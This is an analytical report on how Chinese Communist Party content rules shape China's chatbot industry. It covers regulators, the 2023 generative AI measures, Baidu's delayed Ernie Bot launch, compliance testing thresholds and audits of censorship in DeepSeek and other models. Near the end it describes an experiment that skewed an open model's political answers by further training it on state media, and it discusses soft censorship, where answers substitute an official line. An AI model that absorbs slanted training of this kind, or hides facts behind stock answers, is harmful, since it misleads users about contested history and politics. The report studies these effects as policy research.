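# Chinese Communist Party content rules and the competitiveness of China's AI industry

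## Who decides what a Chinese chatbot may say?

China requires chatbots that serve the public on the mainland to follow the Chinese Communist Party's political line. The companies behind them must screen what goes into their models and what comes out. If a service can influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with a regulator. Since 2023, analysts have argued over whether these rules hold back the country's AI industry. Those who think so often conflate three complaints, that the rules delay products, make the models worse, and drive customers away, but a rule can have one of these effects without the others. Its effects depend largely on the stage of making a chatbot at which it applies.

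### Where political control can enter a model

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece should come next. Developers build the model in stages. In pre-training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece in an enormous training corpus (text and other data, much of it from the web). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to improve later predictions. This can take months and a great deal of computing power. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so developers then tune it. They train it on good answers, have people or other programs rate its attempts, and adjust the parameters again towards answers that rate well. When the company puts the model online, it usually adds filters, separate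 programs that check the user's questions and the model's answers.

A censor can intervene in the training corpus, during tuning, or through a filter. Deleting documents from the corpus should keep the model from learning about a subject, but facts about any well-known event appear in so many places that removing them all is hard. Tuning can train the model to decline a question or give the official line, though the underlying knowledge may remain in its parameters. A filter blocks the exchange without changing the model. A hard refusal gives the user no answer at all. Soft censorship, in which the answer omits sensitive facts or substitutes the official line, is much harder for the user to notice.

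Some Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A downloaded model retains the effects of tuning but doesn't include the filters that run on the company's servers.

### The Propaganda Department and the internet regulator

The Party sets the political line, and its Central Propaganda Department (officially the Publicity Department in English) is in charge of spreading and policing it. The Department directs ideology, media and publishing. Its head, Li Shulei, is also a member of the Politburo, the couple of dozen leaders at the top of the Party. He still held both posts in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神中央宣讲团在中宣部宣讲* (2026), a report on a meeting at the Department.

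The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) gave the Department the government's authority over press, publishing and film. It supervises the content of publications, manages copyright and the import of foreign publications, and organises the review of films. It does this work under state names, such as the National Press and Publication Administration and the China Film Administration, so a publisher who deals with the national press regulator is dealing with a Party department.

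Chatbots are mostly the responsibility of a different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that drafts and enforces most rules on public AI services. The CAC grew out of the propaganda system. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in 2011 to clean up online content. The office's first director was also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. In 2014 the office merged with the staff of a new Party group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, and in 2018 the Party raised the group to a commission. The China scholar Rogier Creemers, interviewed in Kuo's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), described the commission as a top-level decision-making body chaired by Xi, with the heads of all the important Party and state bodies as members.

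The CAC is both the commission's office and a state regulator, an arrangement officially called "one institution with two nameplates." The State Council formally appoints its deputy directors. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) announced the most recent appointment, that of Zhang Yongjun, in September. But the State Council's 2018 list of its institutions puts the CAC under the Party's Central Committee.

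The most visible link between the CAC and the Propaganda Department is Zhuang Rongwen, who has directed the CAC since 2018 and is also a deputy head of the Department. Official biographies list the Department post first, as does the introduction to his December 2026 essay in the Party journal *Qiushi*, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang, 2026). In the essay, Zhuang repeats Xi's warning that the Party cannot pass the test of long-term rule unless it passes the test of the internet. He includes large models and AI agents in what internet regulators must now govern, and says more than 1,300 generative AI services have completed their filing, the official term for registration.

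The public record suggests that the Propaganda Department itself writes little of China's AI regulation. It signed none of the three binding regulations that matter most here, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that the CAC drafts the rules and then brings in ministries as co-signatories, which wins their support and helps with enforcement. Xi sets the general direction and does not appear to have managed the details.

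The Department did help issue some broader documents. In September 2021 nine bodies issued guidance on the algorithms behind online services, and DigiChina's full translation, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), lists the Department second among the signatories. The guidance called for algorithms to follow the correct political direction and for regulators to study the ideological risks they create. It set goals for the next three years and left binding duties to later regulations. In August 2021 the Department had also helped issue guidelines on arts criticism, which targeted recommendation algorithms too, according to Caixin's *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (2021).

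The phrase "Propaganda Department mandates", used in commentary on Chinese AI, is partly shorthand. The Department sets the Party line, and the CAC turns it into duties for companies. But the chatbot regulation also names press and publication authorities among the bodies that supervise generative AI, and at national level that authority is the Propaganda Department under its state name. The broadcasting regulator, which did sign the regulation, is also charged with carrying out the Party's propaganda policies. China Media Project's *When Reform Means Tighter Controls* (2018) shows that the official description of the regulator's role lists this among its chief duties. Cao Shumin, its director at the time of signing, had become a deputy director of the CAC only the year before. Outsiders know very little about how these bodies deal with one another in private. In 2022, DigiChina could find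 no public report of any meeting of Xi's commission.

### From a news app to an algorithm registry

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows the rules that now cover chatbots back to a dispute over Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), a news app launched in 2012 by ByteDance, the company that later launched TikTok. Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app simply matched people with what interested them, that it should not teach them values, and that it did not need an editor-in-chief.

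The Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, responded within weeks, arguing in an editorial on 23 December that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 the paper criticised recommendation algorithms on its website on three consecutive days. That December the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers and criticised them for vulgar content and for running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its social news channel with one that promoted the Party's account of events. Even so, in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently shut down another ByteDance app, which was popular for jokes. Zhang apologised publicly and promised to bring the algorithms into line with national values.

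Some of the complaints were fair by any standard, such as those about Toutiao's dubious medical advertisements. According to Sheehan, the deeper problem was that Toutiao let a machine decide which stories to show the public, when the Party had always been able to find a person responsible for that decision. Chatbots make this problem worse because no person writes or approves their answers.

Regulators began with stopgap rules. In 2019 they sorted online content into categories to encourage, discourage or ban, and told platforms to adjust their recommendation systems accordingly. In December 2020 the Central Committee added recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake images or sound made with AI) to its list of topics for legislation, and the CAC started drafting regulations. Sheehan reports that a single regulation may draw on more than a hundred outside experts, and that a draft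 circulates inside the CAC and then among the ministries before the public can comment on it.

The regulation on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. It requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and show suitable material in prominent places, such as front pages and lists of popular searches, according to DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). It also created the algorithm registry. Any provider whose algorithm can sway public opinion or mobilise people must file a description of it and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service, and must undergo a security assessment. Sheehan writes that when CAC officials first met companies to discuss their filings, the officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted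 to metaphors.

A second regulation dealt with "deep synthesis", the use of AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video. The term came from the policy institute of Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, which wanted a less sinister word than "deepfake". Providers had to keep to the correct political direction, label what their systems produced, and review both users' prompts and the output, by machine or by hand. The CAC completed the regulation on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On paper it already covered most of what a chatbot does, but officials had designed it with face-swapping videos in mind and decided that they needed new rules.

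| Document | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on algorithms | Issued September 2021 | CAC, Central Propaganda Department, and the bodies for education, science, industry, public security, culture, market regulation and broadcasting |
| Recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | CAC, and the bodies for industry, public security and market regulation |
| Deep synthesis | In force January 2023 | CAC, and the ministries for industry and public security |
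| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | CAC, and the bodies for economic planning, education, science, industry, public security and broadcasting |

### What the Interim Measures require, and of whom

The central law for chatbots is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The measures came out in July 2023, after a stricter draft in April, and took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, pictures, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company also counts as a provider if it sells access to a model through a programming interface so that other firms can build it into their own products.

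The Measures require generated content to uphold the core socialist values, an official Party list that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. They prohibit content that incites subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system, encourages separatism, endangers national security or damages the national image. They also prohibit terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Many governments would ban some of this content, but the political rules are far vaguer than the others, and the Measures give companies no list of forbidden questions to check in advance. A later technical standard, the Basic Security Requirements, turned these general duties into numerical tests.

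Providers have duties at every stage at which control is possible. They must use training data from lawful sources and take effective steps to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. For tuning, they must write clear rules for data labellers, train them and check samples of their work. Once the service is running, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities. The provider also has the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, so a chatbot company cannot rely on Zhang Yiming's old defence that the software only matches people with what they want.

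Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment and a filing in the algorithm registry. The Measures borrow this procedure from the 2022 regulation. The text of that regulation allows a company to file shortly after it starts offering a service, but in practice a public chatbot needs its filing before launch. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning or public criticism, order corrections, and in serious cases suspend the service. Companies presumably fear suspension most. The CAC can also have other agencies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

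The drafters of the Measures deliberately exempted companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Zou and Zhang, two legal and media scholars, describe the Measures as aimed at the risks of public-facing services, above all the safety and security of content. A bank can run a model for its own staff without filing under the Measures. A company that serves only customers abroad also seems exempt under the wording.

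A laboratory can train a model before it needs permission to offer it, which matters a great deal for competitiveness. Suppose a company spends half a year on a new model and the regulator then takes three months over the filing. The company loses three months of revenue and user feedback, which may hurt badly, but its research suffers much less. Its researchers can keep testing the model and start on the next one. If the law required a licence to begin training, they could do neither while they waited. A slow approval is therefore weak evidence that a company's research has fallen behind.

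The exemption has limits. Laws on data security and personal information still apply in the laboratory. Inspectors can also require the provider of a public service to explain where its training data came from, how much there was and what rules the labellers followed. A company that hopes to launch in China has good reason to consider the content rules while it is still collecting training data, since cleaning the data afterwards could mean paying for the training twice. The position is less clear for a company that wants only to publish its model's parameters, because the Measures regulate services and do not mention open-weight models.

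## Did the rules delay chatbots in 2023, and how far did regulators give way?

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, unveiled a chatbot called Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, but the general public could not use it until 31 August, 168 days later. The record suggests that censorship caused only part of the delay, since the product wasn't ready at first and was only later waiting for permission.

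### Ernie Bot from unveiling to release

A week before the unveiling, Baidu employees told the *Wall Street Journal* that the bot still struggled with some basic functions, according to Slashdot's *Baidu Scrambles To Ready China's First ChatGPT Equivalent Ahead of Launch*. Engineers were still training the underlying model, and Baidu had asked other teams to lend staff and scarce chips. At the unveiling, Feng and Pan reported, the chief executive, Robin Li, used slides and recorded video instead of a live demonstration. Only people with invitation codes could try the bot, NDTV reported, though companies could apply for access through Baidu's cloud service. Li conceded that the bot wasn't perfect and said Baidu was showing it "because the market demands it", according to Inquirer's *China's answer to ChatGPT?*. Baidu's shares in Hong Kong fell by as much as 10%.

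Early testers found Baidu's Ernie chatbot usable but weaker than OpenAI's. Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* described a bot with good Chinese that made factual errors and avoided political questions. One detailed user review, quoted in The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023), gave it 65 out of 100, against 90 for GPT-4. Baidu also had little spare capacity. By August its system could handle more than thirty times as many queries per second as in March, so a free nationwide launch in the spring would have been very hard to run.

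By May, Baidu was describing a different obstacle, government review. Li told investors that new technology had to pass review before large-scale deployment, that Baidu had applied, and that it would launch widely once it had approval, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *百度 (BIDU) 2023 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. In June, Baidu said that a newer version of its bot had overtaken the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in general abilities, Fortune (2023) reported. On 22 August, Li was still waiting for approval, according to the transcript of the next call, Statementdog's *百度 (BIDU) 2023 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Baidu received approval on 31 August and opened the bot to everyone the same day.

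Approval therefore explains roughly two to three and a half months of the delay, counting from either the improved model in June or the call in May. This estimate may be too high, because executives talking to investors have a motive to present a product as finished. It may also be too low, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT with plenty of faults, and without a review Baidu might have done the same in March. The rules also raised the standard a chatbot had to meet before its maker considered it ready. ChatYuan, another Chinese chatbot, had been suspended within days of its launch, so a Chinese company had more to fear from an embarrassing answer than an American company did.

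The wait hurt Baidu less than it might have. ChatGPT was not available in China, and regulators had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group not to offer it, so Baidu's potential users could not easily turn to OpenAI instead. Meanwhile, Baidu moved from version 3.0 of its model to 3.5, released a coding assistant in June, and had tens of thousands of cloud customers testing Ernie Bot. But it lost feedback from ordinary users. After Ernie Bot's public release, Li reported a significant rise in queries and said users' comments had helped refine the model, according to Insider Monkey's *Baidu, Inc. (NASDAQ:BIDU) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

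Baidu also lost much of its lead over domestic rivals, because the regulator cleared several of them at once. *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (Dong, 2023) lists eight organisations in the first group: Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Huawei, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek were preparing to follow. The regulator cleared the first eight only 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, which suggests that officials had done most of the reviewing beforehand.

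### What the regulators conceded

The CAC published its draft on 11 April, less than four weeks after Baidu's presentation, and the final text is dated 10 July. *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (The China Project, 2023) called this turnaround unusually quick. The CAC seems to have decided even faster. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, dates its internal approval of the final version to 23 May, 13 days after comments closed on 10 May.

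The table compares the draft, translated into English by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
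| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that can influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report it; no deadline |
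| Users | Real-name registration; no profiling | Neither clause appears |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warning, suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning or suspension; no fine |

The most important change was to the requirement for truth and accuracy. Training data from the web is full of errors and contradictions, and a language model produces likely text, which is often false. In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan call the draft's standard effectively impossible to meet. Under the final rules, a company can comply by making a serious effort, even if its chatbot still gets things wrong.

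Dropping the three-month deadline for retraining models helped companies less clearly. Retraining is an expensive way to fix a bad answer, and users keep finding new ones. But Irene Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, read the clause as a grace period that let officials avoid shutting down too many products. If that reading is right, removing the deadline also took away some of the companies' protection.

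The draft's scope may have been narrower than the English translation suggests. The translation applies the draft to research and development in general, but the Chinese sentence can also mean development intended to serve the public. The final text removed the ambiguity with an explicit exemption. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, whom Teng quoted that August, thought the narrower scope might show that Beijing believes there is an AI race in which it must stay competitive.

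The limit on security assessments probably helped specialised tools more than chatbots like Ernie Bot. A general chatbot will discuss almost anything, so its maker would probably struggle to argue that it has no influence on public opinion. Regulators also gave up little by dropping the fine, since the maximum was 100,000 yuan and Baidu's revenue in the second quarter of 2023 was 34.1 billion yuan. They kept the power to suspend services.

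The CAC conceded very little on politics. The draft required content to reflect the core socialist values, and the final text requires providers and users to uphold them. The final text kept all the political bans. The CAC did drop a few loosely worded phrases, such as the draft's ban on any content that might upset the economic order.

### Who asked for the changes

Singer and Sheehan describe the pushback against the draft as unprecedented. Chinese scholars held round tables and published proposed amendments, while big technology companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. Sun and Zeng write that regulators also appear to have taken into account the views of Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, and of research institutes affiliated with government bodies such as the industry ministry.

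These companies and scholars wanted looser provisions, and they got them on data quality, deadlines and scope. The evidence that they caused the changes is circumstantial, since it rests on the final text resembling their suggestions. Other parts of the government also wanted lighter rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed the final Measures second, after the CAC, and signature order is one sign of influence in Chinese government. Sun and Zeng point to three new articles that promote innovation, industrial applications and shared computing and data.

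Baidu saw some advantage in regulation. In May, when only the draft rules were public, Li told investors that early regulation would raise the bar to entry and that Baidu was well placed for it. A large company with two decades of experience censoring search results could expect to handle the paperwork better than a start-up. In August, Li said the final version was more about innovation than regulation.

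### Has approval become easier?

Singer and Sheehan report that 64 generative AI services completed their filing in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and they take this as a sign that regulators had grown more confident in their control of chatbots. But approvals for public release began on 31 August 2023, so the first figure covers only about four months. The monthly rate rose from about 16 services in that period to about 20 in 2024.

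Filings accelerated in 2025 and 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that another 446 services completed their filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748. The latest detailed notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 on 31 October 2026, which means about 50 services a month were added in 2026. The figure of more than 1,300 that the agency's director gave in December is consistent with this pace.

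Makers of products built on a model that has already completed its filing only have to register with the local internet office, and 955 had done so by the end of October. A start-up can therefore avoid the national filing by using someone else's filed model.

These totals don't show how long applicants wait or how many give up, and the number of companies that want to launch a service has grown too. Still, it is hard to argue that a regulator clearing 50 services a month is blocking launches, even if it may have done so in the summer of 2023.

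### Does Beijing tighten when it feels strong?

Singer and Sheehan explain the concessions of 2023 as part of a cycle. China's leaders loosen controls to help companies grow when they feel behind in technology, and reassert ideological control when they feel strong. The economy has a similar effect, because a government can more easily tolerate damage to an industry when growth is healthy.

From 2017 to early 2020, China invested heavily in AI and imposed few rules on it. During the crackdown that followed, the CAC wrote its regulations on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. China was confident at the time because it led the world in facial recognition and its economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. In the same period, American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips, growth fell to 3.1% for 2022, and youth unemployment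 reached 21.3% in June 2023. Beijing now needed its AI companies to catch up, and it softened the draft rules. It also postponed its plans for a general AI law and kept adding rules for particular uses.

Singer and Sheehan suggest another reason why officials could be less strict. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so if it produces something forbidden about Taiwan or Tiananmen, only one user reads it, whereas a social media post can reach millions. The user can share a screenshot, but social media censors can then treat it like any other post. This seems plausible, though Singer and Sheehan offer it as a possibility and cite no official who has said so.

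The cycle fits 2023 well, but Singer and Sheehan built it partly from that year's events. Events since early 2025, when the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek restored official confidence, are a better test. Even so, a mixture of tightening and loosening would not refute them, because they note that China now has strong AI companies but a weak economy, which push policy in opposite directions.

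They cite new labelling rules as an early sign of tighter control. Regulators adopted the rules in March 2025, and since that September providers have had to mark AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. The timing fits the cycle, but the deep synthesis regulation had already required labels since January 2023. The rules mainly address deception, which worries governments everywhere, though they also have some political use because labels help officials trace rumours. By February 2026 regulators were acting against false information that people had spread without AI labels, according to a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

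The Basic Security Requirements, which became a formal national standard in November 2025, are the later measure most concerned with ideology, because they require tests of how a chatbot handles political questions, alongside other risks. But they are weak evidence of a change in regulators' attitude, because the first draft dates from the catch-up period, and Singer and Sheehan themselves say that the standards, though burdensome, gave developers a clearer path to compliance.

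A month after the standard took effect, some officials still hesitated to regulate too much in case it condemned China to "second-tier status" behind the United States, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. DeepSeek had apparently not reassured everyone in Beijing. Despite these concerns, authorities had recently removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months.

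The rules on humanlike AI, in force since 15 July 2026, had the most visible effect on products. They cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not tools for work. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the features of their chatbot apps, Doubao and Qwen, that let users create their own characters, tutors and companions. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao app in June. Qwen's users lost their chat histories, and people protested the loss.

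This hurt companies and users, but it had little to do with the Party line. The rules' target suggests that regulators were concerned about emotional dependence, and the 2023 Measures already required providers to guard against addiction among minors. Regulators did not ban all humanlike services, since one was among the 133 services that completed their filing in September and October. ByteDance and Alibaba may have decided that policing millions of user-made characters was not worth the effort, although ByteDance told Doubao users only that it was adjusting product functions.

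Since 2025 Beijing has added rules on deception and companionship, kept its political tests, and approved ordinary chatbots faster than before. A simple cycle of tighter and looser control does not describe this combination well. Work on the general AI law may also be resuming. In July 2026 the NDRC called for faster work on the law, according to that month's digest from Merits & Tree. Singer and Sheehan associate the NDRC's rise with the looser policy of 2023.

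## What do filtering and testing cost, and do they weaken the models?

Regulators clear far more chatbots now than in 2023, but every applicant still has to prepare for review. Most of that work follows the Basic Security Requirements. The current version is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but its purpose is to support filing, so a company that wants to launch has little choice but to meet it. It keeps the main thresholds of the technical document it was based on, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024).

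### From raw data to a filing

A start-up that wants to offer a text chatbot in Chinese and English must sample each source of training data before collecting anything from it, whether the source is a website, a data supplier or a ready-made dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company cannot use that source. After collecting the data, it must sample again and apply the same limit. "Illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 kinds of risk, including subversion and separatism but also pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy, so a good part of this work has little to do with the Party line. The company must then filter all the data it keeps.

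The finished corpus and the model both have to pass spot checks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the corpus | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
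| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The 98% pass rate applies only to the software scan. The 4,000 items that people read can include up to 160 failures, twice as many as a 98% rate would allow. For a corpus of a billion documents, the scan covers at least 100 million, and if it covers exactly that many, up to two million may fail.

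These limits are a little tighter than they look. If exactly 4% of the corpus is bad, the company will fail the hand check about half the time because of sampling chance. To cut that risk to about one in 25, the bad share has to fall to 3.5%. The 2025 standard also requires a separate sample for each type of data, so a company that trains on text, images and video has to do the hand check three times.

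The software needs a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which the company must update at least once a week. The standard sets a minimum for each of 17 risks, but these add up to only 2,500 keywords, so the company has to work out most of the list itself.

To test answers, the company writes at least 2,000 questions and revises them every month. The standard defines an answer as the model's original output, before any further processing, so a company can't pass just by adding a strict filter to a model that gives prohibited answers. It has to tune the model too, which helps explain why some Chinese models keep part of their censorship after people download them. Tuning also adds review work, because a second person must approve every example that annotators prepare for safety training.

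A chatbot that refused every question would probably pass the test of its answers, since a refusal contains nothing illegal. The standard prevents this with the last check in the table, which uses questions that a model must not refuse. These must include at least 20 questions each on China's system, beliefs, national image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot that refuses whenever a user mentions Chinese politics will probably fail. The easiest way to pass both refusal tests is to answer such questions with the official version, so the rule protects users from needless refusals but also pushes companies towards soft censorship.

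The company can do the assessment itself or pay an outside agency. The 2024 document required the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance to sign an in-house assessment. The regulator then does its own checks. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that a special CAC team audited it in the company's conference room, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. The company failed the first time for reasons it didn't fully understand, and asked other companies for advice. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said.

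After launch, the company must screen what users type and suspend those who keep entering banned content. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets companies choose their own limit, as long as they tell users. The company must also have enough monitoring staff for the size of its service and repeat its assessment after every important update.

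### Two thousand questions or seventy thousand?

The *Wall Street Journal* has published two sets of figures that seem hard to reconcile. In July 2024 it reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party, according to the extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024). In December 2025 the newspaper described a test with 2,000 questions, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025).

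The figure of 2,000 was already in the February 2024 document, five months before the first report, and both versions give it as a minimum. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that Beijing cut the burden by at least nine-tenths. Regulators most likely asked for far more than the written minimum. The *Journal*'s higher figures came from people familiar with the matter, and without a similar account from 2025 it is impossible to tell whether the practice has changed.

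The 9to5Mac headline also merges two tests. The 2,000 questions check whether answers are safe. The requirement to refuse at least 95% applies to a separate bank of at least 500 questions.

### Who bears the cost?

No company or regulator appears to have published the cost of compliance in yuan, but the standard allows a rough estimate of the labour. If a reviewer needs a minute for each item, reading 4,000 pieces of training data and judging 1,600 answers takes about 93 hours, a little over two working weeks. At the same speed, one person would need 29 weeks to judge 70,000 answers. Either workload would be negligible for Alibaba, but the second would be a significant burden for a company with ten employees.

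Even the 29-week figure leaves out filtering the whole corpus, retuning a model that fails and testing it again, which is probably the expensive part. In July 2024, Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* pointed out that companies can't use the developers and computing power used for this work to make their models faster or more useful. But not all of this spending is a cost of censorship, since American companies also pay to limit violent and harmful output. Foreign researchers told the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography (Woo 2025, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*).

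A small industry of agencies now helps companies prepare for the tests, according to *Journal* reporting cited by 9to5Mac. Their fees would be the closest thing to a market price for compliance, but they don't seem to be public either.

The burden falls more heavily on small companies. In the 2023 essay *AI in Chains*, Qi argued that big technology companies might find the filing straightforward, while for small ones it would take time away from fixing bugs and releasing new versions. Companies that had outsourced data labelling would also have to start training and certifying the labellers. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, iFlytek, MiniMax and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard, so they presumably know better than a newcomer what an inspector wants to see. Small companies can avoid some of this work by building on a model that has already been filed.

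Zhipu AI, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, warned investors about the burden of complying with at least six Chinese AI regulations, including rules on content censorship, data security and military use, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. The Biggish calls this the first time an AI company has quantified regulatory friction in a public filing. But the number of regulations doesn't measure the cost of complying with them, and companies going public have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. The warning shows little more than that Zhipu considers the rules worth mentioning to investors.

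### Can filtering narrow what a model learns?

Censoring the training corpus could do more lasting damage than censoring answers, because tuning can't easily supply knowledge that a model never acquired. Qi argued that filtering would make the corpus less broad and diverse, and models less capable as a result. For example, a history of the 1980s may mention the Tiananmen protests once and otherwise cover price reform, universities and village life. If a crude keyword filter removes the whole document because of that one mention, the model can't learn from the rest of it.

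Companies have ways to limit the loss. Woo reported that developers add foreign sites such as Wikipedia to stay competitive, because much of the Chinese web is already censored, and that some then remove pages with keyword filters and blacklists. The 5% limit allows this because a site as large as Wikipedia can hold thousands of pages on forbidden subjects and still stay below it, so a company can keep the site and delete those pages. The 2024 document also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, but the 2025 standard's section on data sources has no such clause.

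The losses should therefore be greatest in modern history, politics, law and journalism. Mathematics and computer code contain few political keywords, and companies can get plenty of both from abroad.

State-backed datasets such as the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus shift part of the screening cost from companies to public bodies, which should help small companies most. Companies must still check the data, because the standard treats a ready-made dataset like any other source. If many companies train on the same approved text, their models may share its gaps and slant.

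An experiment described by Fortune (2026) suggests how strong that slant could be. Researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model whose original corpus contained very little Chinese state media, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The altered model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had described it as an autocracy. The articles were concentrated at the end of training and might have less effect if scattered through a much larger corpus. The reported results also concern political answers, so they don't show that state text makes a model worse at anything else.

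### Why do refusal rates run from 2% to 85%?

Published refusal rates for Chinese models vary widely, even for the same model, mostly because researchers differ in how they choose questions and what they count as censorship.

For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had suppressed. In February and March 2025 they asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on each one, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's own programming interface. Only 12 requests (1.9%) ended in a hard refusal, either an error message or an empty reply. In another 72 cases (11.1%), the model mentioned the topic in the reasoning it writes out before answering, but the answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Censorship was most common on topics about the legal system, politics and history. None of the 20 unrelated comparison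 topics triggered either kind of censorship.

The 11.1% estimate of soft censorship is probably too low because it is based on a keyword count, and an answer can include every keyword and still give only the official line.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, got far higher figures for the same model. They tested 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the subjects. But they counted stock answers praising China as censorship, as well as refusals. In a larger set of 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, 97.3% of its responses were stock answers and 2.7% were refusals. The two audits therefore agree that R1 seldom refuses outright.

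Naseh and colleagues built the larger set from questions on Reddit and Twitter, plus some written by GPT-4o. They removed any that three American models flagged as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored. R1 therefore scores 100% by design, and the set is more useful for comparing other models. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of them, or 0.13%.

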